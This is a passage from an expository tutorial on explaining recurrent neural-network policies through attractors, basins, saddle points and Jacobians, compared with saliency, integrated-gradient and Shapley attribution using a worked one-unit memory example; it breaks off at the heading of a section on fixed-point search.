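# Attractors and trajectories as explanations of neural-network policies

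## Networks with memory, and the vocabulary of states and attractors

A policy is the rule an agent uses to turn what it observes into an action. The agent may be a robot, a character in a game or a program that controls a power plant. Its policy is now usually a neural network that takes in numbers from a camera or other sensors and outputs an action, or a probability for each available action. Many of these networks learn by reinforcement learning. The agent acts and receives a reward, a number that measures how well things went, and a training algorithm adjusts the network's weights to increase the total reward over time. Programmers don't specify how the network should earn that reward, so training produces a working policy without explaining its method.

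Researchers describe a policy in two broad ways. Feature attribution scores each input by its influence on one output, for instance each pixel of a game screen by its influence on the decision to jump. The scores form a saliency map when laid over the image. A dynamical description, which applies to policies with memory, specifies which internal conditions the network settles into, how it passes from one to another, and how large a disturbance each can absorb. The terms come from the mathematics of dynamical systems, and a network with a single unit can illustrate most of them.

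### Why a policy needs memory

An agent rarely observes everything relevant to its decision. A self-driving car, the example in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), has cameras and other local sensors but no complete picture of the city. In *Warming up recurrent neural networks to maximise reachable multistability greatly improves learning*, Lambrechts, De Geeter and colleagues (2021) test long-term memory with a smaller and more precise example, the T-Maze. The agent starts at one end of a corridor, where a signal indicates whether the treasure lies up or down after the junction at the other end. Along the corridor, it observes only that it has not yet reached the junction. Its observation at the junction is the same whichever turn is correct, so a policy that used only that observation could do no better than guess.

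Problems of this kind are called partially observable Markov decision processes. In *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains*, Tao, Guo and colleagues (2025) formally define a problem as partially observable when the earlier history improves predictions of the next observation and reward beyond what the latest observation and action allow. One of their examples is a version of the game Battleship in which the agent learns only whether its last shot hit, so it has to keep its own record of where it has fired. In principle, an agent could use its whole history to calculate the probability of every possible state of the world, and act on those probabilities. The exact calculation takes too much computation in practice, as *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, and policies learn to summarise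 the history in a vector of numbers instead.

A recurrent network builds this summary one step at a time. It carries a hidden state h from each time step to the next and combines it with the new input x:

h(t+1) = F(h(t), x(t))

The function F is the same at every step, and training sets its weights. Another function computes the action from the hidden state and, in many designs, the current observation. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (Al Mubasher and Awad, 2026) defines "state" strictly, as the variables that, together with the present input, determine what happens next without the full past. If the signal in the T-Maze leaves no trace in h, the network has lost it. The vector has a fixed length however long the history grows, a bottleneck that *Reinforcement Learning with Complex (valued) Memories* (2026) lists among the limitations of recurrent networks. Transformers, the architecture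 of most large language models, instead look back over a window of earlier inputs.

A good score from a recurrent policy does not prove that the policy uses its memory. Tao and colleagues compared agents on simulated walking tasks with some measurements hidden. On two of these tasks, recurrent agents that received positions but no velocities outperformed memoryless agents that received both. Memory can at best restore the missing measurements, so the advantage must have come from something else about the network or its training. Determining whether a given policy retains anything, and in what form, requires examining its hidden state.

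### A memory made of one unit

A single unit can carry the signal in the T-Maze. Its hidden state is one number, and its update rule is

h(t+1) = tanh(2h(t) + x(t))

The function tanh maps any number to one between −1 and 1. It leaves small numbers almost unchanged and flattens out for large ones. The signal at the start of the corridor is +1 for "up" and −1 for "down", and the input is 0 everywhere else.

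Suppose that the state is 0 when a signal of +1 arrives. The next state is tanh(1), or 0.762. After that the unit receives no input, so each new state depends only on the previous one. The next state is tanh(2 × 0.762), or 0.909, and the following steps give 0.949, 0.956 and 0.957. The state then stays at about 0.957, however long the corridor is. A signal of −1 produces the same values with the opposite sign, ending at about −0.957. The sign of h at the junction determines the turn.

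The state space of this network, meaning the set of all its possible hidden states, is the interval between −1 and 1. The sequence 0, 0.762, 0.909, 0.949 is a trajectory through it. A fixed point is a state that the update rule leaves unchanged while the input stays constant. With zero input, the fixed points are the solutions of h = tanh(2h), which are 0, about +0.957 and about −0.957.

Only the outer two fixed points can serve as memories, because only they are stable. Stability depends on the slope of the update rule, which is the factor by which a small displacement grows or shrinks in one step. The slope at a fixed point h is 2(1 − h²), which is 2 at zero and about 0.17 at ±0.957. A state that starts at 0.01 moves to 0.02, 0.04 and 0.08, and keeps growing until tanh levels off and the state settles at +0.957. A displacement of 0.01 from +0.957 shrinks to 0.0017 in one step. In the trajectory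 above, the distance from the fixed point falls from 0.196 to 0.048, 0.009 and 0.0015, and the ratio of successive distances approaches 0.17. A stable fixed point is the simplest kind of attractor, a state or set of states to which all nearby trajectories converge.

The memory lasts because the weight is 2. With a weight of 0.5, the same signal produces states of 0.762, 0.363, 0.180 and 0.090, which continue to decay towards 0. As the weight rises past 1, the slope at zero rises above one, the point at 0 becomes unstable and two new attractors branch off from it. Mathematicians call a qualitative change of this kind a bifurcation, and this particular one a pitchfork. Vecoven, Ernst and Drion (2020), in *A bio-inspired bistable recurrent cell allows for long-lasting memory*, proved that this bifurcation occurs in a cell with the unit above at its core, and built networks out of such cells.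 They tested whether the networks could output the first number in a random sequence after reaching the end of it. When the number had to be retained for 600 steps, two standard designs, the LSTM and the GRU, did about as badly as guessing, with mean squared errors near 1, while the better of the two bistable designs had an error of 0.0005.

Despite that result, Lambrechts and colleagues found that standard designs can hold several attractors. Most classical recurrent networks have a single stable state before training, and on tasks with long delays their error began to fall only as the number of attractors grew. The group then adjusted the initial weights so that different input sequences led to different attractors before training, and ordinary cells learned long delays much better. The difficulty thus lay largely in the initial weights. However, the extra attractors sometimes made the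 networks less precise on tasks that call for fine numerical detail.

### Basins, and what an input does to them

An attractor's basin of attraction is the set of starting states whose trajectories lead to it. In the one-unit memory, every positive state is in the basin of +0.957, every negative state is in the basin of −0.957, and the unstable point at 0 separates the two basins.

The position of the border determines which disturbances the memory survives. If the state is +0.957 and a stray input of −1 arrives, the state drops to 0.723, which is still on the positive side, and climbs back once the input ends. Three such inputs in a row carry the state to −0.160, after which it settles at −0.957 and the memory has flipped. A single input would have to be below about −1.92 to flip it. The effect of an input on this network therefore depends on its size, the state when it arrives, and the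 inputs that follow.

For the same reason, fixed points depend on the value of the input. If the input stays at −1, the unit has only one attractor, near −0.995, and every trajectory goes to it. The unit has two attractors only when the constant input is between about −0.53 and +0.53. Lambrechts and colleagues therefore formally define a basin for a given input as well as a given attractor. A list of fixed points is incomplete without the input used to find them. Because a policy in use receives an input that changes at every step, the choice of a constant input for the analysis needs a justification.

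### More than one unit: Jacobians, eigenvalues and saddle points

A working policy has hundreds of units, and its state space has as many dimensions. The effect of adding dimensions can be seen with just two units. Two unconnected copies of the one-unit memory form a network that can hold two yes-or-no facts, and its state space is a square. Each unit can rest at −0.957, 0 or +0.957, so the network has nine fixed points. The four with both units away from 0 are attractors, and their basins are the four quarters of the square. The fixed point at the centre repels in every direction.

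The other four, such as (0, 0.957), are saddle points, which attract along some directions and repel along others. At (0, 0.957), a disturbance of the second unit dies away, while a disturbance of the first doubles at each step. *Interpretation of the Intent Detection Problem as Dynamics in a Low-dimensional Space* (Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo, 2024) describes how saddles draw in trajectories from a wide region along their stable directions and send them to different attractors along an unstable one, so the border between two basins runs through them. A trajectory that starts near such a border often approaches the saddle and stays near it for a while before leaving to one side. Lambrechts and colleagues at one point count a fixed point as an attractor if at least one other state converges to it, which would include saddles. The stricter requirement that all nearby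 states converge excludes them.

In one dimension, a single slope determined whether a fixed point was stable. In many dimensions, the Jacobian replaces that slope. It is the matrix of partial derivatives that gives the effect of a small change in each unit on the next state of every unit. For the pair of units at (0, 0.957), the matrix has 2 and 0.17 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. In a connected network, the off-diagonal entries are not zero, and a disturbance of one unit spreads to others. Usually there are still directions in state space, called eigenvectors, along which a small displacement changes only in length. The eigenvalue is the factor by which that length changes at each step. Eigenvalues can also come in complex pairs, in which case the displacement rotates as it grows or shrinks. A fixed point is stable if every eigenvalue is smaller than 1 in magnitude, repels in all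 directions if every one is larger, and is a saddle if some are smaller and some are larger.

A second matrix of derivatives describes how the network's next state changes with its input. *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems* (Smith, Linderman and Sussillo, 2021) calls it the input Jacobian, to distinguish it from the recurrent Jacobian, which describes how the next state changes with the current one. In the one-unit memory, an input of 0.1 moves the state by about 0.1 if the state is 0, but by less than 0.01 if the memory has settled at +0.957.

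Linearising the network means replacing it near a fixed point with its Jacobian. The Hartman-Grobman theorem guarantees that the linear system behaves in qualitatively the same way as the true one close enough to the fixed point, provided that no eigenvalue has a magnitude of exactly 1. This exception matters because one of the most useful kinds of memory falls under it, although Smith and colleagues regard it as a theoretical gap that has caused no major trouble in practice.

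### Lines, loops and rates of separation

The one-unit memory can hold one of two values. To retain a quantity such as a distance travelled or a running count, a network needs a continuous range of values at which it can rest. The simplest example is a unit without the tanh and with a weight of 1, h(t+1) = h(t) + x(t), which adds up its inputs and stays at the total when they stop. A larger network can do the same with a line attractor, a line of fixed points with an eigenvalue of 1 along the line and smaller eigenvalues across it. Disturbances that push the state off the line die away, and inputs move it along the line. Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues cite earlier studies of networks that classify texts as positive or negative, in which the hidden state moves along such a line as the network reads, accumulating evidence from the words.

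Trained networks seldom produce an eigenvalue of exactly 1. If the eigenvalue is 0.99, the only true fixed point is 0, and a stored value halves in about 69 steps. That decay hardly matters in a task that lasts ten steps. A slow point is a state that the update rule changes very little, so the network stays near it for a long time. Most line attractors in trained networks consist of slow points as much as fixed ones, so whether "attractor" is the right word depends on how long the task lasts.

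Behaviour that repeats instead of coming to rest corresponds to a limit cycle, a closed loop in state space to which nearby trajectories converge. Changing the sign of the weight turns the one-unit memory into a simple example. Under h(t+1) = tanh(−2h(t)), almost every starting state ends up alternating between +0.957 and −0.957, and the alternation resumes after a small disturbance. Larger networks can trace smooth loops with many steps per cycle. Such a loop stores how far through the cycle the system is, which a fixed point cannot do.

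The Lyapunov exponent is the mean exponential rate at which two nearly identical trajectories separate. Because it averages along the whole path, it is a better guide away from fixed points than the eigenvalues at any single place, which the trajectory soon leaves. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, estimate it by running a policy twice, with a tiny displacement in the second run, and averaging the logarithm of the factor by which the gap changes at each step. For the one-unit memory, the exponent is ln 0.17 ≈ −1.8 at the attractors and ln 2 ≈ +0.7 at the unstable point. Nearby trajectories converge when the exponent is negative and diverge when it is positive. If diverging trajectories also stay within a bounded region without ever settling, the system is chaotic.

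A negative exponent shows that trajectories converge, but identifying the shape of what they converge to requires separate evidence. The one-unit memory, for example, has a negative exponent but no cycle. Li and colleagues therefore make too strong a claim when they call a negative value the defining signature of limit cycles.

### Drawing a trajectory

Researchers can't directly plot a path through a space of several hundred dimensions, so they usually use principal component analysis. The method takes a large set of recorded hidden states and finds the direction along which they vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures most of the remaining variation, and so on. These directions are called principal components, and the standard plot in this field shows the states along the first two or three. The method also gives a rough measure of how many dimensions a network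 uses. Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues follow a common convention and count the components needed to account for 95% of the variance.

An early picture of this kind comes from Sussillo and Barak's *Opening the Black Box* (2012, usually cited as 2013). They trained a network of 1,000 units to hold three bits, each of which an input pulse could set to +1 or −1. A plot of the first three principal components shows eight attractors, one for each combination of bits, with trajectories running between them. The plot does not show the brief pulses that cause these movements, because they lie in other dimensions. To examine a single transition, Sussillo and Barak had to draw a different view that included the direction of the input. Variance measures how much the states move along a direction, not how much that direction matters to the computation. Two trajectories that cross in the plot may also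 be far apart in the full space.

### Where the approach came from

The physicist John Hopfield popularized the idea that an attractor can be a memory. *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities* (Hopfield, 1982) describes a network that recovers a whole memory from any sufficiently large part of it. Each unit is either on or off. From time to time, it adds up the weighted signals from the other units and turns on if the sum exceeds a threshold, or off if it doesn't. Hopfield gave a formula for choosing the weights to make a desired set of patterns stable. If the connection between any two units is equally strong in both directions, each switch lowers a quantity analogous to energy or leaves it unchanged, and the network must eventually stop changing.

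In Hopfield's simulations, a network of N units could hold about 0.15 N patterns before errors in recall became severe. In one set of trials with 30 units and five stored patterns, about 85% of runs from random starting states ended in a stored memory, and 10% ended in stable states with no obvious meaning. An attractor may therefore have no function, which is a reason for caution about explanations that only list attractors. With random weights and no symmetry, most runs still reached a stable state, but a few fell into simple cycles or wandered chaotically within a small region.

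*Memorisation and forgetting in a learning Hopfield neural network* (2025) tracks the fixed points of a Hopfield network as it learns. The first memories appear when the fixed point at 0 loses its stability and two attractors branch off from it, as happens in the one-unit memory when its weight passes 1. Later memories are new attractors that appear together with saddle points.

Randall Beer, a computer scientist then at Case Western Reserve University, took the mathematics Hopfield had used for networks with no body or surroundings and applied it to agents. In *A dynamical systems perspective on agent-environment interaction* (1995), he modelled agent and environment as two coupled dynamical systems that are in general jointly responsible for the agent's behaviour. In *On the Dynamics of Small Continuous-Time Recurrent Neural Networks* (1995), he gave a fairly complete account of what circuits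 of one and two neurons can do, and showed that even small circuits can behave chaotically.

The agents came from artificial evolution, in which a program randomly varies a population of networks and keeps the more successful ones. In *Evolution and Analysis of Dynamical Neural Networks for Agents*, Gallagher and Beer evolved a one-legged walker with 22 neurons that catches falling objects. They traced the swing of its leg mainly to two motor neurons. Feedback from the leg's angle sensors drives these neurons back and forth between two fixed-point attractors. They also evolved agents that lose their sight as soon as they start to move and have to reach the object from memory. One could travel only to a few set positions, while another covered most of the range. This difference resembles the one between separate attractors and a line attractor, but Gallagher and Beer had not analysed the memory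 agents and did not establish how they retained the location.

Hopfield had chosen the memories in advance, and Beer's circuits were small enough to analyse neuron by neuron. Neither condition holds for a large network that has learned its task from examples or rewards. Sussillo and Barak treated such a network as an unknown dynamical system and searched it numerically for fixed and slow points. They hypothesised that the linearised behaviour around these points would reveal how the network performs its task. In the three-bit network, they sometimes found more than one saddle point between the same two attractors. Networks designed to store eight patterns have no such duplicates, and the task does not require them.

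## Deciding whether a question calls for input attribution or for dynamics

Finding a network's fixed points takes effort, and many questions about a policy don't require them. An engineer who wants to know why a car braked at a shadow may only need to confirm that the shadow mattered, which feature attribution can often do in seconds. Whether attribution is the right tool depends on what its scores measure, which varies by method.

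### What an attribution score measures

Gradient saliency is the simplest method. It takes the derivative of an output, such as the score for the action "jump", with respect to each input, and treats the size of the derivative as the input's importance. The derivative measures only how much the output would change if that input changed by a tiny amount and everything else stayed the same. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017) object in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* that such a change may have no physical meaning. Moving a game screen in the direction of the gradient tends to produce an image that the game could never display.

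A gradient can also be near zero for an input that contributed a great deal, if the units it acts on have reached the flat part of their range. Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, deals with this by comparing the input x with a baseline x′, such as a blank image. The method averages the gradient along a straight path from the baseline to the input, and multiplies the average by the change in each input:

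IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

The scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), the difference between the output at the input x and the output at the baseline x′. This property is known as completeness. Each score is the share of that difference attributed to one input feature, so a different baseline can give different scores.

Perturbation methods change part of the input and run the network again. Greydanus and colleagues developed one for policies that play Atari video games. They blur a small patch of the current frame around the pixel (i, j), and compare the network's action scores π before and after:

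S(t, i, j) = ½ ‖π(I₁, …, Iₜ) − π(I₁, …, I′ₜ)‖²

I₁ to Iₜ are the frames so far, and I′ₜ is the current frame with the patch blurred. The score measures how much the policy depends on the detail in that patch of the current frame. Earlier frames and the memory the network has built from them stay intact. *Reconstructing Actions To Explain Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports that perturbation methods were considerably better than other attribution methods for reconstructing the actions of Atari agents.

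Changing one input at a time fails when two inputs can replace each other. If either of two signals is enough to make a car turn right, deleting just one changes nothing, and both appear irrelevant. Shapley values, which come from a 1953 paper by Lloyd Shapley on dividing the gains from cooperation, avoid this by considering every combination of inputs:

φᵢ = Σ_C [|C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n!] × [v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C)]

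The sum runs over every set C of inputs that leaves out i, n is the number of inputs, and v(C) is the output when only the inputs in C are known. So φᵢ is the average change in the output from adding input i, over all the orders in which the inputs could be added.

*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) illustrates input attribution with a car at a junction. A road sign shows a direction, right, and a distance, 10 miles. The car turns right with probability 1 if it has both pieces of information and 0.5 if it has neither. Suppose either piece alone is enough to raise the probability to 1. Adding the direction then raises the probability by 0.5 if it is added first and by 0 if it is added second. Its Shapley value is the average, 0.25, and the distance also gets 0.25. If only the direction matters, it gets 0.5 and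 the distance gets 0.

The policy doesn't specify what the car would do with half of the sign missing, so the analyst needs a rule for working that out. Beechey and colleagues average the action probabilities over all situations that share the known values, weighted by how often the policy encounters them. This can give credit to information that the policy never uses. The car in their example follows the arrow and ignores the distance, but on its route "10 miles" always appears with a right arrow. Knowing the distance is therefore enough to predict the turn, and the distance gets a score of 0.25. Another rule is to fill in missing values as if the inputs were independent. An input that the policy ignores then always scores zero, but the calculation includes combinations that never occur.

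The usefulness of input attribution also depends on which output is being explained. Many reinforcement-learning agents also estimate their future reward, and some researchers have applied Shapley values to that estimate. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023), an earlier paper by the same three researchers, argues that the results explain neither the agent's behaviour nor its performance. In their later noughts-and-crosses example, two perfect players always draw, so the expected reward is zero in every position and no square affects the estimate. Yet an agent that couldn't see its opponent's two marks in a row would fail to block them and would lose.

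Exact Shapley values take a lot of computation because the number of input combinations doubles with each added input. Beechey and colleagues describe a Minesweeper board of 16 squares, with about 175,000 possible states, as near the limit of what is feasible. Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, train one network to predict the policy's output when some inputs are missing, and another to predict the Shapley values. They prove that the method recovers the exact values if the networks are expressive enough and training finds the best solution, which practical training can't guarantee.

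### Fifty steps of the one-unit memory

We can compare these methods on the one-unit memory, h(t+1) = tanh(2h(t) + x(t)), which settles near +0.957 or −0.957 depending on the cue. Suppose a cue of +1 arrives at step 1, when the state is 0, and all later inputs are 0. At step 50 the agent goes up if the state is positive and down if it is negative, so the cue completely determines the action.

By the chain rule, the gradient of the step-50 state with respect to the cue is a product with one slope for each update:

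∂h(50)/∂x(1) = [1 − h(2)²] × [2(1 − h(3)²)] × … × [2(1 − h(50)²)]

The first slope is 0.420. The next four are 0.347, 0.200, 0.172 and 0.167, and the remaining 44 are about 0.166 because the state has almost reached the fixed point by then. The first five slopes multiply to 8.4 × 10⁻⁴ and the other 44 to 5.3 × 10⁻³⁵, so the gradient is about 4.5 × 10⁻³⁸. A saliency map based on this gradient would show the cue as irrelevant.

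The near-zero gradient is correct. Raising the cue from 1 to 1.1 makes practically no difference fifty steps later, because both trajectories converge to the same attractor. The updates that keep the memory stable by shrinking disturbances also shrink the effect of a small change in the cue, so the gradient vanishes. A near-zero gradient therefore doesn't show whether the network has lost the input or stored it securely.

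Integrated gradients should do better. With "no cue" as the baseline, the exact score is the difference between the two final states, 0.957. But almost all of this difference comes from cues extremely close to zero, where the gradient is 2⁴⁸ (about 2.8 × 10¹⁴). Software approximates the integral by evaluating the gradient at a limited number of points. With thirty evenly spaced midpoints, the first is at a cue of 0.017, so the approximation misses the jump and gives a score below 10⁻³⁰. If the baseline is one of thirty equally weighted points, the score is about 10¹³. Checking completeness exposes both errors, because neither score is close to 0.957.

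At step 50, the perturbation score of Greydanus and colleagues can't detect the cue because the cue is no longer in the current frame. They knew of this limitation, since their own agents had a recurrent memory of 256 units. In a preliminary experiment, they shrank the memory vector by 1% and measured the change in the policy. The memory appeared most important in Pong and Breakout just before the ball reached the paddle, although they warned that the policy might be sensitive to any disturbance at that moment. In the one-unit memory, shrinking the settled state by 1% moves the next state by only 0.0016, so the test would make the memory look unimportant even though it determines the action.

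Deleting the cue and rerunning all fifty steps does reveal its influence, because the state then stays at 0 and the agent has no basis for choosing. Shapley values over the whole input history also give the right answer. If both cues are equally common and the agent guesses when the cue is missing, the cue gets a value of 0.5 and each of the 48 blank inputs gets 0. This case is simple enough to solve by inspection, but a direct calculation would involve 2⁴⁹ combinations of inputs.

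Deleting the cue doesn't show how the network held the choice. The unit without the tanh just adds up its inputs. It ends at 1 with the cue and at 0 without it, so the deletion test gives nearly the same result as it does for the tanh unit. But the two units respond very differently to anything that happens between the cue and the decision.

Once the one-unit memory has settled at 0.9575, a single input reverses the choice only if it is below −1.915, because the update doubles the state before adding the input. Just after the cue, the state is only 0.762, so an input below −1.523 is enough. Two equal inputs in a row reverse a settled choice if each is below about −1.21. Inputs that stay above −0.53 never reverse a settled choice, however long they continue, because the unit still has an attractor on the positive side. In the adding unit, small inputs accumulate, so 21 inputs of −0.05 reverse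 the choice, as does a single input below −1.

### Attribution in trained sequence models

An odd-looking attribution map is hard to interpret because nobody knows in advance what a trained network retains. In *Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications*, Yadav and Subbian (2025) applied 14 methods to a model that predicts, every five minutes, whether an intensive-care patient will develop circulatory failure within 12 hours. The model uses up to seven days of data on 231 clinical measurements. For each of two patients, they compared the maps for two consecutive time steps. The gradient, Shapley-based and deletion methods produced markedly different maps, although a patient's condition would hardly change that much in five minutes. The gradient and Shapley-based methods also assigned most of the credit to the current step and almost none to earlier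 ones.

This evidence is suggestive at best, because it consists of heatmaps for two patients with no measure of how much the maps changed. The selected steps also fall during episodes of circulatory failure, while the prediction task covers only patients who are not already in failure, so the model may have been operating outside its training conditions. The model might also be erratic, in which case an erratic map would be accurate.

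The lack of attribution to earlier measurements also has two possible explanations. The model may rely mainly on current measurements, or it may use earlier ones in a way that small changes don't reveal, as in the one-unit memory. Removing the earlier measurements and checking whether the prediction changes would help to distinguish the two. Yadav and Subbian instead recommend methods that learn which inputs to mask and can favour smooth changes over time. The resulting maps may be easier to read, but some of their smoothness then comes from the method rather than the model.

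Successive values in a time series usually resemble each other, which causes a separate problem for input attribution. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) examines this problem using series of two inputs, for which the correct attribution is known. The later input x₂ is a multiple of the earlier input x₁ plus random noise. One model's output is a multiple of x₂ alone, so x₁ affects the output only by influencing x₂. A second model uses both inputs directly. By the paper's standard, x₁ should score zero in the first model and above zero in the second.

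ShapTime, an adaptation of Shapley values to time series, gave x₁ scores of 1.27 and 1.60, so it credited an input that had no direct effect. TS-MULE, a related method, scored 0.01 and 0.40, which the paper also counts as a failure, although the error is small. KernelSHAP and TimeSHAP, two other Shapley-based methods, passed, as did all four gradient methods. Despite the paper's broader claims, the problem affects particular methods rather than attribution in general.

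All eight methods failed a second test, but its standard is debatable. The researchers removed the noise, so that x₂ was always an exact multiple of x₁, and added a term to the model that is zero whenever this relationship holds. The new model gives the same outputs as the simple one on all real data, so the researchers required a score of zero for x₁, but every method gave a positive score. However, the new model does use x₁, and its output would change if a faulty sensor altered x₁ alone. Someone explaining ordinary operation may prefer a score of zero, but someone looking for ways to disrupt the policy needs the positive score.

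In a recurrent network, input attribution also requires choosing how to pass credit back through the state. In many networks, each update multiplies the old state by a factor that depends on the input. Suppose the old state is 1 and the factor 0.5 for the baseline, and they are 2 and 0.9 for the actual input. The product then rises by 1.3, from 0.5 to 1.8. Multiplying the change in state by the actual factor credits 0.9 to the state and leaves 0.4 for the factor. Using the baseline factor instead gives 0.5 and 0.8, and using the midpoint gives 0.7 and 0.6. All three splits account for the whole change, but over ten such steps back, a unit of credit shrinks to 0.35 with the actual factor, 0.03 with the midpoint and 0.001 with the baseline factor.

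Kakati and Puhan (2026), in *MambaLIFT*, measured the consequences in VMamba, an image classifier whose recurrent state moves across positions in the image instead of moments in time. They produced maps for 1,000 images with each of the three rules. The scores always added up to the correct total, but the maps differed. Maps made with the actual factor had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the midpoint maps, while those made with the baseline factor had one of only 0.54. The baseline image mattered even more. Replacing a uniform image of average colour with a black one produced maps whose correlation with the originals was only 0.11.

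Kakati and Puhan also tested whether the attribution to memory predicted the effect of removing it. With random noise as the baseline, their method attributed 30% of the output difference to differences carried forward in the state. Stopping the network from carrying those differences forward raised the score for the predicted class by 29% of the output difference, although one might have expected a fall from the attribution. Completeness is therefore a useful check on the arithmetic, but it is not evidence that removing a component would have the effect its score suggests.

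### From a saliency map to a claim about the policy

Input attribution faces obstacles besides memory. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) studied how researchers used saliency maps to explain game-playing agents, and tested three such explanations on agents with no recurrent memory. They collected 46 claims from 11 papers. In all 46, researchers interpreted bright regions as the agent's focus, and in 40 they also proposed what the agent had learned. Only three claims had support from further experiments.

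Saliency maps gave poor support for a popular claim that agents playing Breakout learn a general skill of aiming at tunnels. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. Good agents often open a tunnel through the wall, and saliency maps light up around it, which suggests that the agents have learned to aim at tunnels. If so, the bright region should follow the tunnel when it moves. Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks sideways and found that the saliency weakened in one direction and strengthened in the other, so the original pattern depended on where the tunnel was.

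Their other tests used Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man. The saliency map often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the player's character. The researchers froze the score, reset it at intervals, replaced it with random numbers or made it count down. These changes reduced the agent's reward by different amounts, but the saliency on the score followed nearly the same course each time. The correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency ranged from 0.04 to 0.27, and was statistically significant in only one case. The policy did depend on the score, as the map indicated, but the map gave little indication of which changes to the score would reduce the reward most.

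Measurements over 1,000 frames of Amidar showed no consistent relationship between an enemy's distance from the player and its saliency. When the researchers moved the enemies, the correlation between distance and saliency was between −0.06 and 0.04 for all five. People watching the saliency maps had mistakenly thought that enemies lit up as they came close, as one would expect if the agent had learned to avoid them.

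Saliency is more reliable for detecting dependence on a wrong cue. Greydanus and colleagues trained agents on game screens with a few extra pixels at the top that encoded an expert player's action. Control agents saw random values in the same pixels. Both groups played at least as well as humans, and the researchers couldn't tell them apart by watching. The saliency maps clearly showed which agents relied on the hints. In a survey of 31 students, the share who correctly judged the control agent to have the more robust strategy rose from 35.5% to 58.1% after they saw the maps. However, the test favoured saliency because the false cue was visible in every frame and the researchers knew where to look.

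*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Beylier, Selder and colleagues, 2025) addresses Atrey and colleagues' criticism by combining saliency maps with experiments. The researchers grouped the pixel scores by object, averaged them over 50 frames and tracked each object's share during training. In Breakout, they compared ten agents from each of four learning algorithms. The bricks came to account for about 60% of the saliency in the DQN and QR-DQN agents, but only about 20% in the A2C and PPO agents. When the researchers changed the colour of the bricks, the DQN and QR-DQN agents lost nearly all their reward, while the A2C and PPO agents played as well as before. Recolouring the score display and a wall had no effect on any of the agents.

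The game scores would not have shown this weakness, because the QR-DQN agents scored about as well as those trained with A2C and PPO. Three other saliency methods also showed the heavy reliance on bricks, so the result did not depend on one way of calculating the map. In a modified version of Pong with a second ball that earned no reward, the agents' saliency maps still highlighted the useless ball, and in separate trials the agents still chased it.

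In a third case, Beylier and colleagues trained a simulated arm to press coloured buttons and found that it relied more on its sense of its own joints than on vision. They suspected that it had memorised where the buttons were. Agents trained with buttons that moved showed more saliency on the buttons but scored far worse, averaging −4.5 against 76.4. Because the comparison is between differently trained agents, it supports the diagnosis less directly than the recoloured bricks do.

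Attribution is also fast. On an ordinary graphics card, Kakati and Puhan measured 0.012 seconds to run the smaller version of VMamba on an image, 0.027 seconds for a simple gradient map and 0.19 seconds for integrated gradients with 30 points. Gradient methods work on any network with usable derivatives, and perturbation methods don't need access to the network's internals. A policy that reacts only to its present input has no hidden state to follow, so attribution with a follow-up experiment is the natural choice.

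Explaining a policy with memory often requires both approaches. Attribution can identify the cue, and a dynamical description can then explain what the network does with it. The table matches common questions to methods, using the one-unit memory as the example.

| Question | Method | Answer for the one-unit memory |
|---|---|---|
| Which input mattered? | Deletion or Shapley values over the whole input history; gradients only for the effect of small changes | The cue at step 1 |
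| What does the network remember, and for how long? | Fixed points, slow points and their stability | One of two values, indefinitely if later inputs stay between −0.53 and +0.53 |
| What would reverse the decision? | Basins of attraction, tested with inputs of different sizes and timings | After +1, one later input below −1.915, or two in a row below about −1.21 |
| What happens after a disturbance? | Eigenvalues near a fixed point; Lyapunov exponents along a trajectory | A small displacement shrinks to about 17% of its size at each step |

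## Finding fixed points and reading a computation from them

The fixed points of the one-unit memory are the solutions of a short equation. A network with hundreds of units has no equation that short, so researchers search for its fixed points numerically, usually with Sussillo and Barak's procedure. An analyst records hidden states while the network performs its task, chooses an input to hold constant, and uses an optimiser to adjust each recorded state until the update rule barely changes it. After removing duplicates and irrelevant results, the analyst computes the Jacobians at the remaining points and uses them to work out what the network keeps and what it forgets, though the choices made at every step can change the answer.

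### Recording states and choosing an input

The recorded states should cover the behaviour in question. For their three-bit memory, Sussillo and Barak drove the network through its switches between memories and picked 600 states at random from those trajectories. If they had left out a switch, the search might have missed the saddle points involved in it. The recording must also include everything the network carries from one time step to the next. An LSTM carries two vectors, a hidden state and a cell state, and *FixedPointFinder* (Golub and Sussillo, 2018), a toolbox for PyTorch and TensorFlow networks, requires both.

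The choice of constant input matters just as much. Zero suits the three-bit memory because its inputs are zero except during brief pulses. Another of Sussillo and Barak's networks produced a sine wave at one of 51 frequencies for as long as an input specified that frequency, so they ran the search with the input held at each of those 51 values rather than at zero. They found a fixed point in the middle of each oscillation. Each point had a pair of unstable directions in which small displacements rotate as they grow, and the speed of rotation closely matched the frequency of the output.

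Setting the input to zero is risky if the agent never sees an all-zero observation, because the search will still return fixed points for it. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, analysed text classifiers with a zero input that represents no actual word. They got the same results with the average of all words, but that average lay within 0.008 of zero, so the two analyses were almost identical. For an agent, a better choice is an observation from the phase of the task under study. Abulikemu, Radmard and colleagues (2025), in *Association-sensory spatiotemporal hierarchy and functional gradient-regularised recurrent neural network*, studied networks that compare two stimuli from memory, and used the constant input that the networks receive during the delays. If no single observation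 is typical, FixedPointFinder can use a different input for each starting state.

### Searching for places where the state stands still

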